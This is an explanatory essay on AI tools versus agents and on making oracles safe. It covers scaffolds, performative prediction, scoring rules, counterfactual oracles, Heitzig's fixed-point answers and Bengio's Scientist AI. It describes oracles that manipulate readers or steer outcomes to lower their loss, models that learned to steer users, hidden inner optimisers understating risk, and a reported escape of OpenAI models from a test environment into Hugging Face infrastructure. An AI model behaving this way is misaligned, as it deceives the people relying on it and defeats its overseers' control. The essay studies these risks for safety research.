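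In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks are hard to divide. Ngo needed to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing about them, for example, and he could not see how separate services would share it. Systems that learn their own internal structure also tend to outperform those whose parts people specify. Finally, the services need a coordinator, and one that plans over long periods, knows a lot about the world and can call on every other service looks rather like the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

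Ngo also expected AI systems to merge because so many tasks use the same abilities. He was largely right about this, since a single language model now translates, writes code and drafts plans. But a general model can still fill a narrow role. Drexler later described "agencies" in which planning models take their goals from prompts, write plans that people can read, and work within limits on time and budget. The safety of such a system depends partly on those limits and on who can change them.

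### How a tool becomes an agent

Turning a tool into an agent doesn't require a new kind of AI. A scaffold, ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and may carry out what it outputs, is enough:

1. A person states an objective, such as moving a program from one programming language to another.
2. The model reads the objective and proposes a step, for example a command to run.
3. The scaffold runs the command.
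4. The scaffold adds the result, including any error message, to the text that the model reads next.
5. The model proposes another step, and the loop continues until the work is done or the time or money runs out.

The third step replaces Karnofsky's instruction to display with an instruction to execute. The model can be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, but the combined system now chooses actions for their expected effects and adjusts when something fails. That makes it an agent, even if its goal ends with the task. Whether the model also has goals from its training is a separate question.

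A scaffold can also keep people involved by waiting for approval before every step, or only before risky ones such as payments and deletions. Users who have approved a hundred harmless steps will be tempted to approve later ones without reading them. Karnofsky expected people to drop some reviews of data collection once they had seen that the process worked. A company can therefore move gradually from a tool to an agent without anyone deciding to build an agent.

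### Why agents might win

The pseudonymous AI writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the drift from tools to agents is hard to stop, because agents are both more useful and better at learning. The commercial half of the argument is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If human review takes up a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in share trading, for example, speeding up the trading program can at most double the overall speed. Customers also want results more than advice, as when they use route-planning software to reach a destination.

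Human review may also become less useful as the AI improves. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the human on the other side, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. A supervisor who no longer has the skill to check the AI's recommendations slows the system down without making it much safer.

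The technical half of the argument is that learning involves choosing actions. Suppose a system has to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a component fails, to within a tenth of a degree. It needs roughly 1,000 test results if the temperatures are random. If it can choose each temperature, it tests the middle of the remaining range every time and needs only 10, since ten halvings divide the range into 1,024 parts. In general, the number of tests needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε when the temperatures are random and to log(1/ε) when the system chooses them. Gwern's real examples include AlphaGo, which learned to play like a professional from records of human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

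An agent can also decline to act. Gwern infers that if an agent learns when not to act, it can match a tool where action is useless and outperform it elsewhere.

This half of the argument is less conclusive, because Gwern counts very different things as actions. A neural network "acts" when it focuses on part of an image or chooses its next training example, and AlphaGo's actions were moves in a board game. A Karnofsky tool could use all of these, because none of them gives a system a goal in the outside world or removes the person who reads its output. The argument is more convincing when a system can learn something only by intervening in the world, as when a robot learns to grip objects, though even then people could approve the experiments in batches.

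### What companies have built

Recent deployment mostly supports the commercial half. For several years people used the most capable language models mainly by reading what they wrote, much as Karnofsky had expected. Companies then connected the models to accounts and command lines. In July 2025 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT subscribers an agent mode, which can browse websites and carry out tasks such as online shopping. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, explains that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

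Long coding tasks change how people supervise AI. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude while it moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, to Rust in 11 days. Just reading the original code in that time would mean reading 34 lines a minute, day and night, so one person cannot have approved the work line by line. The engineer set the objective and judged the results, which is still control, but not the kind Karnofsky described.

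In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite the same project. They expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to keep falling by a factor of at least four a year. Tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too. For example, if a hypothetical job needs $10,000 of computing and $1,000 of human review, review is 9% of the cost today. After three years of fourfold reductions, computing would cost about $156 and review would be 87% of the total.

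People can face pressure to automate a task without facing pressure to hand over control of a company or a country. Drexler accepts that speed will force people to give up many tactical decisions, such as steering a vehicle or launching a defensive missile. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority over strategy, where quality matters more than speed, because a system that could make excellent decisions could also offer them several excellent options. Ngo replies that a company has little use for a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice, and may end up with an automated system whose goal is to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. The deployments so far don't settle the dispute. In shopping and porting code, people chose a bounded task for the AI to carry out, which fits Drexler's view that they will keep control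 of strategy but undermines the idea that they will approve each action.

### What law could change

Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Liability would make it more expensive for companies to leave people out. Suppose that checking an action costs $5 and would prevent a 1-in-10,000 chance of $1 million in damage. On average, the check prevents $100 in damage. A company that expects to pay for only 1% of the damage saves $1 by checking, so it skips the check. It would check if it had to pay for all of the damage.

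It is difficult to decide who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a hypothetical accident that several parties could have prevented, including the developer, who could have made the model more reliable. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the law places duties on persons, so it is unclear how an AI system could break it. LawAI wants developers to design agents that refuse illegal actions, and to support this it proposes giving agents legal duties without making them persons.

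Rules for products would also miss some of the most capable systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, which no customer was using, escaped from the test environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office about the incident. Such reports help regulators learn from accidents, but they arrive after the agent has acted.

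A law could also directly require human approval for certain actions. The example of biomedical research shows that an industry can function under such rules. But requiring a signature doesn't guarantee that the signer has understood the plan, and the chess example suggests that understanding gets harder as the tools improve.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should go further and favour tool-like systems over agents. It attributes the pressure towards risky AI to an economy organised around growth, and proposes treating AI as a shared resource. Compared with a new liability rule, this addresses the incentives that Gwern describes more directly, but it depends on economic reforms that are much harder to achieve.

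### When people supply the goals

Even if tools stay tools, their users' goals still matter. Google Maps gives a bank robber the same route as anyone else. Users can also cause harm without malice. If the grid company pays its engineers according to the outage count, they may approve the loosened thresholds even when the tool shows them the risk of a blackout. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* attributes present harms, such as financial instability and online radicalisation, to systems that optimise without being aligned, not to conscious machines.

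Drexler lists empowering bad actors among the main risks of AI services. Gwern quotes a similar warning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a question-answering AI working exactly as intended could still give its operator a decisive strategic advantage.

A more recent argument about catastrophe without agency extends this to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith's dangerous system has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. According to the newer argument, a catastrophe requires all three, but the machine needs only the capability because people can supply the rest. For example, a system could be superb at hacking, persuasion and analysis but never set itself a goal. An intelligence agency could direct it to break into foreign government networks, manipulate public debate and make other institutions dependent on services that only the agency can provide.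 People would decide when to act, when to hide and how to deal with countermeasures. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a much smaller precedent in which people supplied the target and the plan.

Whether the agency lies in the people or the machine matters for prevention, even though the two together have everything on Carlsmith's list. Conspirators have to communicate, move money and coordinate, which leaves evidence that investigators know how to look for. They also have limited attention, so they can direct only so many systems at once. This also limits how much damage tools can do compared with agents that direct themselves.

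A general AI tool has a wider range of uses than other technologies that can serve good or bad purposes, such as pathogens and cyberweapons. It could help with hacking, propaganda and weapons research, and anyone who obtains a copy can make more. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that a run costing $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. One existing achievement they say might become cheap is an AI run that found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. The same list of vulnerabilities would be valuable to an attacker.

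Solving alignment for autonomous agents would not automatically solve this problem, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants would also serve a would-be dictator. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but then it no longer computes and displays whatever the user asks for. The refusals also offer no protection if the dictator controls the training.

Autonomous agents may still be the greater danger in the long run. Defenders of the argument reply that capable tools would arrive first, perhaps years earlier, and so deserve attention sooner. That reply was more persuasive before companies began selling agents to the public. But the worry about users' goals still applies, because an agent that obeys its owner raises it equally.

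It is also uncertain whether misuse could permanently disempower humanity. The outcome would be no less catastrophic for everyone else if a small ruling group survived, but that group would have to win power and never lose it. Thorstad's objection applies here too, because showing that AI would help people seize power is far from showing that they would succeed on that scale. Drexler expects AI services to help with detection and defence as well, and argues that no one gains overwhelming power while others have comparable capabilities. That protection would fail if a single government or company had far better tools than everyone else.

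## Oracles and predictions that change what they predict

Suppose that people with good intentions use an AI that can act in the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, calls such an AI an oracle. An oracle can tell engineers what would happen if they loosened the thresholds on an electricity grid, but it cannot loosen them itself.

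The definition restricts what the system can do but not what it optimises for. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from a deliberately pessimistic case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward if it escapes human control, and has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead someone to release it. A system that maximises reward would give that answer to any question. Isolating the computer would not prevent this, because the answer still has to reach a person, and the oracle affects the world when that person acts on it, much as a human adviser does.

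Rewarding an oracle for accuracy can give it an incentive to influence people, even if it gets no reward for escaping, because an answer can affect whether it turns out to be true.

### How a forecast changes the outcome

A prediction is performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts once people read it. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, performs an act rather than just describing one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a route planner whose fastest route becomes congested because so many drivers follow it, which makes the forecast false. Other forecasts come true because people act on them.

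*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. If the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the chance of success becomes the number it announced, although 0.8 is unstable. All three answers would be accurate, and the founder's question doesn't determine which one the oracle should give.

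The oracle's training might settle it. Suppose the developers penalise squared error. The oracle announces a probability r, and the event then has probability p once people have read the announcement. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (p − r)² + p(1 − p).

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this split to show where the problem arises. The term (p − r)² measures how far the announcement is from the true probability, and p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect forecaster. If the announcement cannot affect the event, p(1 − p) is fixed, and the oracle does best by announcing p. If the announcement can affect the event, the oracle may also lower its penalty by making the event easier to predict.

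Heitzig gives a formula for how the startup's chances respond to each possible answer, and the expected penalties follow from it:

| Announced chance of success | Chance once people have read it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Of the three accurate answers, 0.8 has the highest penalty, although the founder would much rather hear it than 0.1. The penalties for 0.1 and 0.9 are equal, so the training objective does not distinguish between a startup that will probably fail and one that will probably succeed. Announcing that failure or success is certain has the lowest penalty. Both answers are off by five percentage points, but they make the outcome more predictable, which lowers the penalty by more than the error raises it.

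The incentive can also favour the worse outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. In their example, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make that the actual probability of a bank run. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) notes as an extreme case that people are far easier to predict once they are dead.

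An oracle could act on this incentive only if it predicted how its readers would react and chose its answers accordingly. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the incentive or to stop the oracle from choosing answers this way.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. After each answer, a random mechanism decides whether people will see it. Usually they do, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally the mechanism erases the answer before anyone can read it. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how accurate the answer was. The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity being predicted, o is the oracle's answer, S is a score for accuracy, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

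The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so manipulating readers cannot increase its reward. It therefore does best to report the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees its answer. People can still use the answer in the many cases where it is not erased.

The design works only if the erasures are genuine. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer may describe a world in which people read the second one's answer, so an oracle's answer again affects the outcome being predicted. The automated system also has to resist manipulation and be able to check the answer. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, the operators must be prepared to test it even when they never see the oracle's answer. Learning is also slow. If the mechanism erases one answer in a hundred,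 the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get feedback on 1,000 of them.

Even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle can be wrong when people read its predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company made a fixed profit. If the forecast was public, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody saw, but not on public ones. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 when the oracle publicly predicted 6. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

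Heitzig uses this gap to object to counterfactual questions in general. People who ask a question know that they will read the answer, so a forecast for a world in which nobody reads it describes a situation they are not in. If the founder's chance of success without any answer is 0.4, a counterfactual oracle gives 0.4, but the chance falls to 0.31 once she and her investors have read that answer.

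Defenders can reply that people often want to know what would happen if no one read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which proposes a variant of the design, observes that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that make themselves false. Engineers who ask about the risk of a blackout next summer need to know what will happen if they do nothing, so that they can prevent it. This reply works for warnings like this one, but it is less convincing for the founder, whose chances depend on how people respond to the forecast itself. She could treat 0.4 as a starting point, but she would still have to work out the response herself, which is the difficult part.

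### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only give answers from a list that its operators consider safe, which in the extreme case contains just yes and no. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's pessimistic assumptions, the oracle would still get the most reward from an answer that frees it, but no such answer is on the list. The list can also define the question. For example, operators who want to know which of five companies' shares will do best next week could list the companies and set the reward at (5 − rank)/4, where rank is the chosen company's place by share performance. The oracle then gets 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for naming the worst.

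Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not stop an answer from making itself true. Investors who learn which company the oracle picked may buy its shares and push up the price. The founder's oracle could have a large effect on her company even if its only permitted answers were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. But to recognise such a question, the operators have to know roughly how people would react to each answer, and they may be no better at predicting that than at predicting the event itself.

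Some questions also have no obvious right answer against which to check the oracle's. If the operators ask which research project on a list to fund and then fund only that one, they cannot tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a random project from the list and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does than the random one.

Answers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the operators believe a five-bit message, which has 32 possible values, is too short to do harm. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits, so they ask two oracles for five bits each. There is no problem if they can check one half before asking for the other. But if they need both halves before they can check either, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

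### Rewarding only the next answer

A single oracle that answers many questions could build up a dangerous message in the same way over time, so Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that its reward depend only on its next answer. An oracle that maximises this reward gains nothing by giving a worse answer today to have more influence next month. Much of the usual reasoning about long-term plans therefore no longer applies.

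But an oracle that ignores later answers can still have an incentive to make the current one easier to get right, because the reward for an answer can depend on that answer's own effects. If the founder's oracle receives its score when the startup succeeds or fails, it scores better on that single question by announcing 0 instead of 0.1.

Developers can go further and train the oracle as though its answers had no effect. After each forecast, they adjust the oracle towards what happened, without giving it credit for having changed what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeating this training leads to forecasts that come true, without favouring the more predictable ones. In repeated versions of the founder's situation, a first forecast of 0.79 would fall towards 0.1 over successive rounds, while one of 0.81 would rise towards 0.9. The oracle has no incentive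 to prefer either result, but the startup's prospects depend on where the training happened to begin.

Training that ignores an oracle's influence on outcomes may still produce an oracle that uses that influence. Hudson describes several ways this could happen. The system might learn to search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score. Developers or customers might keep whichever versions have the best record, and a version that steers events could have a better record than an honest one. A model trained only on historical data might keep maximising accuracy after release, when it can also do so by influencing the outcome.

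*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a simple test for this behaviour. Researchers tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They repeat the question after telling the model that they will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments when told they will follow its answer, it may be choosing futures that are easy to predict.

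### What honest reporting requires

A scoring rule converts a forecast and an outcome into a reward. It is strictly proper if a forecaster that cannot influence the outcome maximises its expected reward only by reporting what it believes. Negative squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both strictly proper.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails for every strictly proper rule once forecasts can affect outcomes. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate. For yes-or-no questions, they found rules that bring it arbitrarily close to accurate if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. These rules are impractical because they resemble paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents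 near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, even impractical rules cannot bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

Boeken and colleagues instead consider changing the question the forecaster answers. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half, and distancing always prevents them. A high forecast then prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it, so no single forecast can be right. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one forecast with distancing and another without it. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

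Conditional forecasts remove one problem but still allow another kind of lie. Suppose someone will take whichever of two actions is forecast as more likely to succeed. Action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 25% of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the person takes A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports only 20% for A, the person takes B instead, so the false forecast is never tested, and the expected error falls to about 0.19 because B is easier to predict.

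The developers could stop rewarding predictability by removing p(1 − p) from the score, which leaves only (p − r)². They do not know p, but Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate this score from repeated cases. If the event happens in a fraction m of n comparable cases, the estimate (m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1) is correct on average. The estimate needs at least two cases with the same forecast, and the founder has only one startup. With enough comparable startups, forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all get a perfect score on average. The score would no longer favor the predictable answers, but something would still have to determine which answer the oracle gives.

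Hudson has two or more predictors compete and scores each relative to the others. Steering the user towards a predictable action helps every competitor equally, so no predictor gains by it. In the example with two actions, suppose the user judges each action by the higher of its two forecasts. If one predictor reports 20% for A and the other honestly reports 50%, the user still takes A. The dishonest predictor's expected error is then 0.34, while the honest predictor's is 0.25.

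Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately credited models for their influence on the user's choice. Without competition, the models learned to steer the user towards actions that were easy to predict. Their forecasts for the chosen actions were very accurate, but their accuracy across all actions dropped, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, the models became more accurate across all actions, and the user's results kept improving. The experiment confirms that models can learn to steer users when their training rewards it, but it gives little evidence about language models trained in more ordinary ways.

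The main proof also assumes that the predictors all know the true probabilities. Competition covers only the choices the user asks about. If a user asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order, a forecast that they will not enjoy the meal could still lead them to order something cheap.

### Leaving the oracle nothing to choose

Heitzig regards the influence itself as harmless, since people consult an oracle precisely because they want its answer to affect what they do. The danger is that several answers would each come true, and a system could learn to choose among them in favour of outcomes with some particular feature. Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, which it builds by a fixed procedure:

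1. Estimate the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, and put that number in the set.
2. For every selection of numbers from the set, estimate what the chance of success would be if the oracle announced that selection. Add the results to the set.
3. Repeat the previous step until nothing new appears. If the numbers keep getting closer to some limit without reaching it, add the limit and continue.

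Whether readers are guided by the whole set or only part of it, the resulting chance of success is one of the numbers in the set. Conversely, each number in the set is the result of some such reading, or a limit of such results.

To state this exactly, let f(C′) be the chance of success if the oracle announces the set C′, with the empty set standing for no answer. The oracle reports the smallest set C that satisfies

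C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

C consists of exactly the chances that would result from announcing its subsets. The smallest such set is called the least fixed point. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that it exists, because enlarging a set can add possible reactions but never remove them. If we required only that announcing C lead to some number in C, the oracle would have to choose again, because {0.1} and {0.9} both meet that weaker condition and have no number in common. The full range from 0 to 1 also meets it, but announcing that range would give the founder no information.

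The oracle's answer to the founder depends on her chance of success without an answer. If that chance is 0.4, the smallest set in Heitzig's worked example runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with some isolated points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because none of the announcements that the procedure considers leads to either value. If the oracle has to report an interval, and readers react to a range no more strongly than they would to some number within it, the answer runs from 0.1, the forecast the founder would reach by asking repeatedly, to 0.4, her chance without an answer. If her chance without an answer were 0.85, the same rule would give 0.85 to 0.9.

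The oracle now has nothing to choose, but a small error in its estimates could turn a grim report into an encouraging one. With the interval rule, a baseline of 0.79 gives a range from 0.1 to 0.79, while one of 0.81 gives a range from 0.81 to 0.9. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version that has to include every forecast that would come true. In the founder's case it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which avoids the sudden jump but gives her little information.

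The predicted reactions are also hard to check, because the oracle announces only one set, and so only one of the many reactions it had to estimate can be compared with what happens. In Heitzig's design, a neural network estimates the reactions and a separate search selects the answer. Developers train the network only for accuracy and must not let the search's choice of answer feed back into that training. The rule for selecting the answer could also serve as a tie-breaker in Bengio and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), where a component outside the predictor decides which predictions to release.

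## Scientist AI, a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

Heitzig's rule removes the choice among self-fulfilling answers, but it still depends on honest estimates of how people would react to each one. Scientist AI is a design for a predictor that could supply those estimates, because nothing in its training would reward one outcome in the world over another. Yoshua Bengio proposed the design and founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

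*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts keep track of uncertainty. Suppose one theory of an electricity grid is 80% likely to be true and implies a 1% risk of a blackout, while a rival theory is 20% likely and implies a 50% risk. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would report 1%. Weighting both theories by their probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108, or about 11%, which would probably change what the grid's engineers do.

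Bengio and colleagues hoped the system would help scientists, check the actions of AI agents and make research on superintelligent AI safer. They also expected it to become safer with more computing power, since its training objective has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to that solution. They contrasted this with evidence that current models become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act. The design keeps intelligence and limits the other two.

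The argument in the 2025 proposal used no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, released in July 2026, adds equations and a more detailed design.

### One sentence through the pipeline

The Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². An ordinary language model learns from such a sentence by predicting its words. Scientist AI would handle it differently:

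1. Software rewrites the sentence as a record of who said it, where and when. The record is true even though the claim is false.
2. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might explain the record. One of them must always be the claim itself, written as a fact about the world. Another might be that the society's members share a false belief.
3. The predictor gives each statement a probability. Training adjusts these probabilities so that together they explain the record and fit the rest of the data.
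4. A user later asks whether the Earth really accelerates upward. The predictor estimates how likely the claim is to be true, which is a different question from how likely someone is to say it.
5. A scaffold checks what releasing the answer might cause, and either releases it or withholds it.

The paper calls the record in step 1 a communication act. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements enter the data as plain facts, and these have their own syntax. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting estimate (the prior) and all the data:

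P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is the context of the question, D_n is the dataset of n records, and P_0 is the prior, which favours theories with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate this exactly for so many statements, so a neural network, Q, approximates it. The paper calls a predictor honest, even when it is wrong, if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the theories it can represent, and not on what the answers would bring about.

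A hypothetical example shows why the society's claim has little influence. Suppose the odds that the claim is true, based on physical measurements alone, are one to a billion. The society might well publish the claim even if it were false, so suppose the publication is only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds then rise to two to a billion. A thousand websites that copy the society barely change the odds, because the group's shared belief already explains the copies.

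In an April 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that language models would start producing claims that the Earth is flat if their training data repeated the idea often enough. The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that the models' answers mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio accepted this and pointed instead to biases that most people share. If he is right, Scientist AI should help most where the majority of writers are mistaken, and less with fringe beliefs that other text already contradicts.

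The check in step 5 uses the same predictor. The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language, and the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of H if it releases the answer and if it releases nothing. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the number would raise the log-odds by about 3.7, so a scaffold with a threshold of 1 would withhold it. The increase for the flat Earth question would be well below the threshold.

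This check assumes that withholding an answer is safe. If a grid operator asks for help during an emergency, withholding the answer could cause a blackout. The paper leaves such cases for separate analysis.

### Training with no reward for consequences

According to Bengio, an oracle's incentive to influence events comes from reinforcement learning. In the interview, he argued that earlier work on oracles assumed developers would train them this way to make good predictions. Such an oracle could gain by lying now to get more computing power later.

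Scientist AI's developers would train it only on a fixed set of past data. Under this method, which the paper calls consequence-invariant training, no update may reward or penalise the predictor for what its released answers cause or are expected to cause. Developers also may not choose between checkpoints, the versions saved during training, by their record after release. This rule closes one of the routes to manipulation that Hudson described, in which developers keep whichever version has the best record. The restraint is unusual for a company, which would normally keep the version that served its customers best. Developers can still record what happened after release and add it to the data for a later training run.

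The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers, and the check for harm depends on those forecasts. Training penalizes a forecast for disagreeing with the posterior, but not for any unwelcome event it would lead to.

The mathematical version of the rule relies on symmetry. If a relabelling of future events leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor could steer the number to +10 by forecasting a move right whenever it is below 10 and left whenever it is above. Swapping left and right turns this into a predictor that steers to −10. Since the two futures are equally likely under the prior, training cannot favour either predictor.

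The paper requires the training to be symmetric, but not each predictor it produces, so one training run might still yield a predictor that steers to +10 and the next a predictor that steers to −10. Symmetry also doesn't rule out steering to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is. The paper therefore still has to show that training will rarely produce a predictor that steers towards harm.

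### The safety bound

The paper counts a predictor as dangerous if using it, even with its own check for harm, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with never answering anything. It sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, meaning how far their answers are from the posterior overall. The main theorem says that at every step t of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor at step t ≤ C_bad × R_shell

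R_shell is the largest fraction of predictors in any band that are dangerous before training, when the network's initial values are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of a band. If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous at the start, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times as common, the probability that training produces one is at most one in a billion. If training could make them a trillion times as common, the bound would be 1, which would rule nothing out.

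Within each band, the dangerous fraction during training is at most C_bad times the initial fraction, which is at most R_shell, so the average over the bands is at most C_bad times R_shell. The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists and does not show that either factor is small. The paper argues informally that both are small, but accepts that nobody can calculate either one directly in practice.

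A simpler result in the appendix does not assume that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if a system based on the exact posterior would be safe, the real system will eventually be safe too. This result does not cover predictors that developers release before their training reaches that point.

Both results also require a safe target. The check covers one answer at a time, and many small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.01, well below the threshold, and the increases add. The total increase of 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. The paper therefore treats the safety of the whole series of answers as a separate condition, which developers would have to check for each use.

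### Hidden goals and shared errors

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training could produce an inner optimiser, a network that searches for ways to reach some goal even though developers trained it for something else. A predictor of this kind might answer almost every question accurately and understate the risk only on the few whose answers decide whether H happens.

The reply in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies whatever the source of the false answers. Serious harm requires many of them, and they have to fit together. Such a pattern should be rare among predictors with the same loss, and consequence-invariant training gives no signal favouring it. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so a hidden plan would have to arise anew each time.

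In the paper's example, the predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. To allow this harm, the predictor would have to wrongly approve 100 dangerous messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

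Errors in neural networks are often far from independent. A monitor that fails to recognise slow manipulation might make all 10,000 errors because of one blind spot, and the fraction would then be closer to 1 in 100. An inner optimiser's errors would also be linked, since one goal would produce them all. The calculation is therefore least reliable in the case that Hubinger's argument is about. The paper calls the figure illustrative and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence. It also warns that harmful errors could be much more common than expected if they lie in directions where large changes to the predictor barely affect its loss.

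The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks would not by itself show that training will avoid them. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare, yet training finds them because the loss guides it towards them. The safety argument requires that nothing similarly guides training towards dangerous predictors, even by accident. Consequence-invariance rules out a direct reward for steering the world, but learning something useful for prediction, such as a detailed model of how strategic people behave, might still bring a network closer to behaving strategically.

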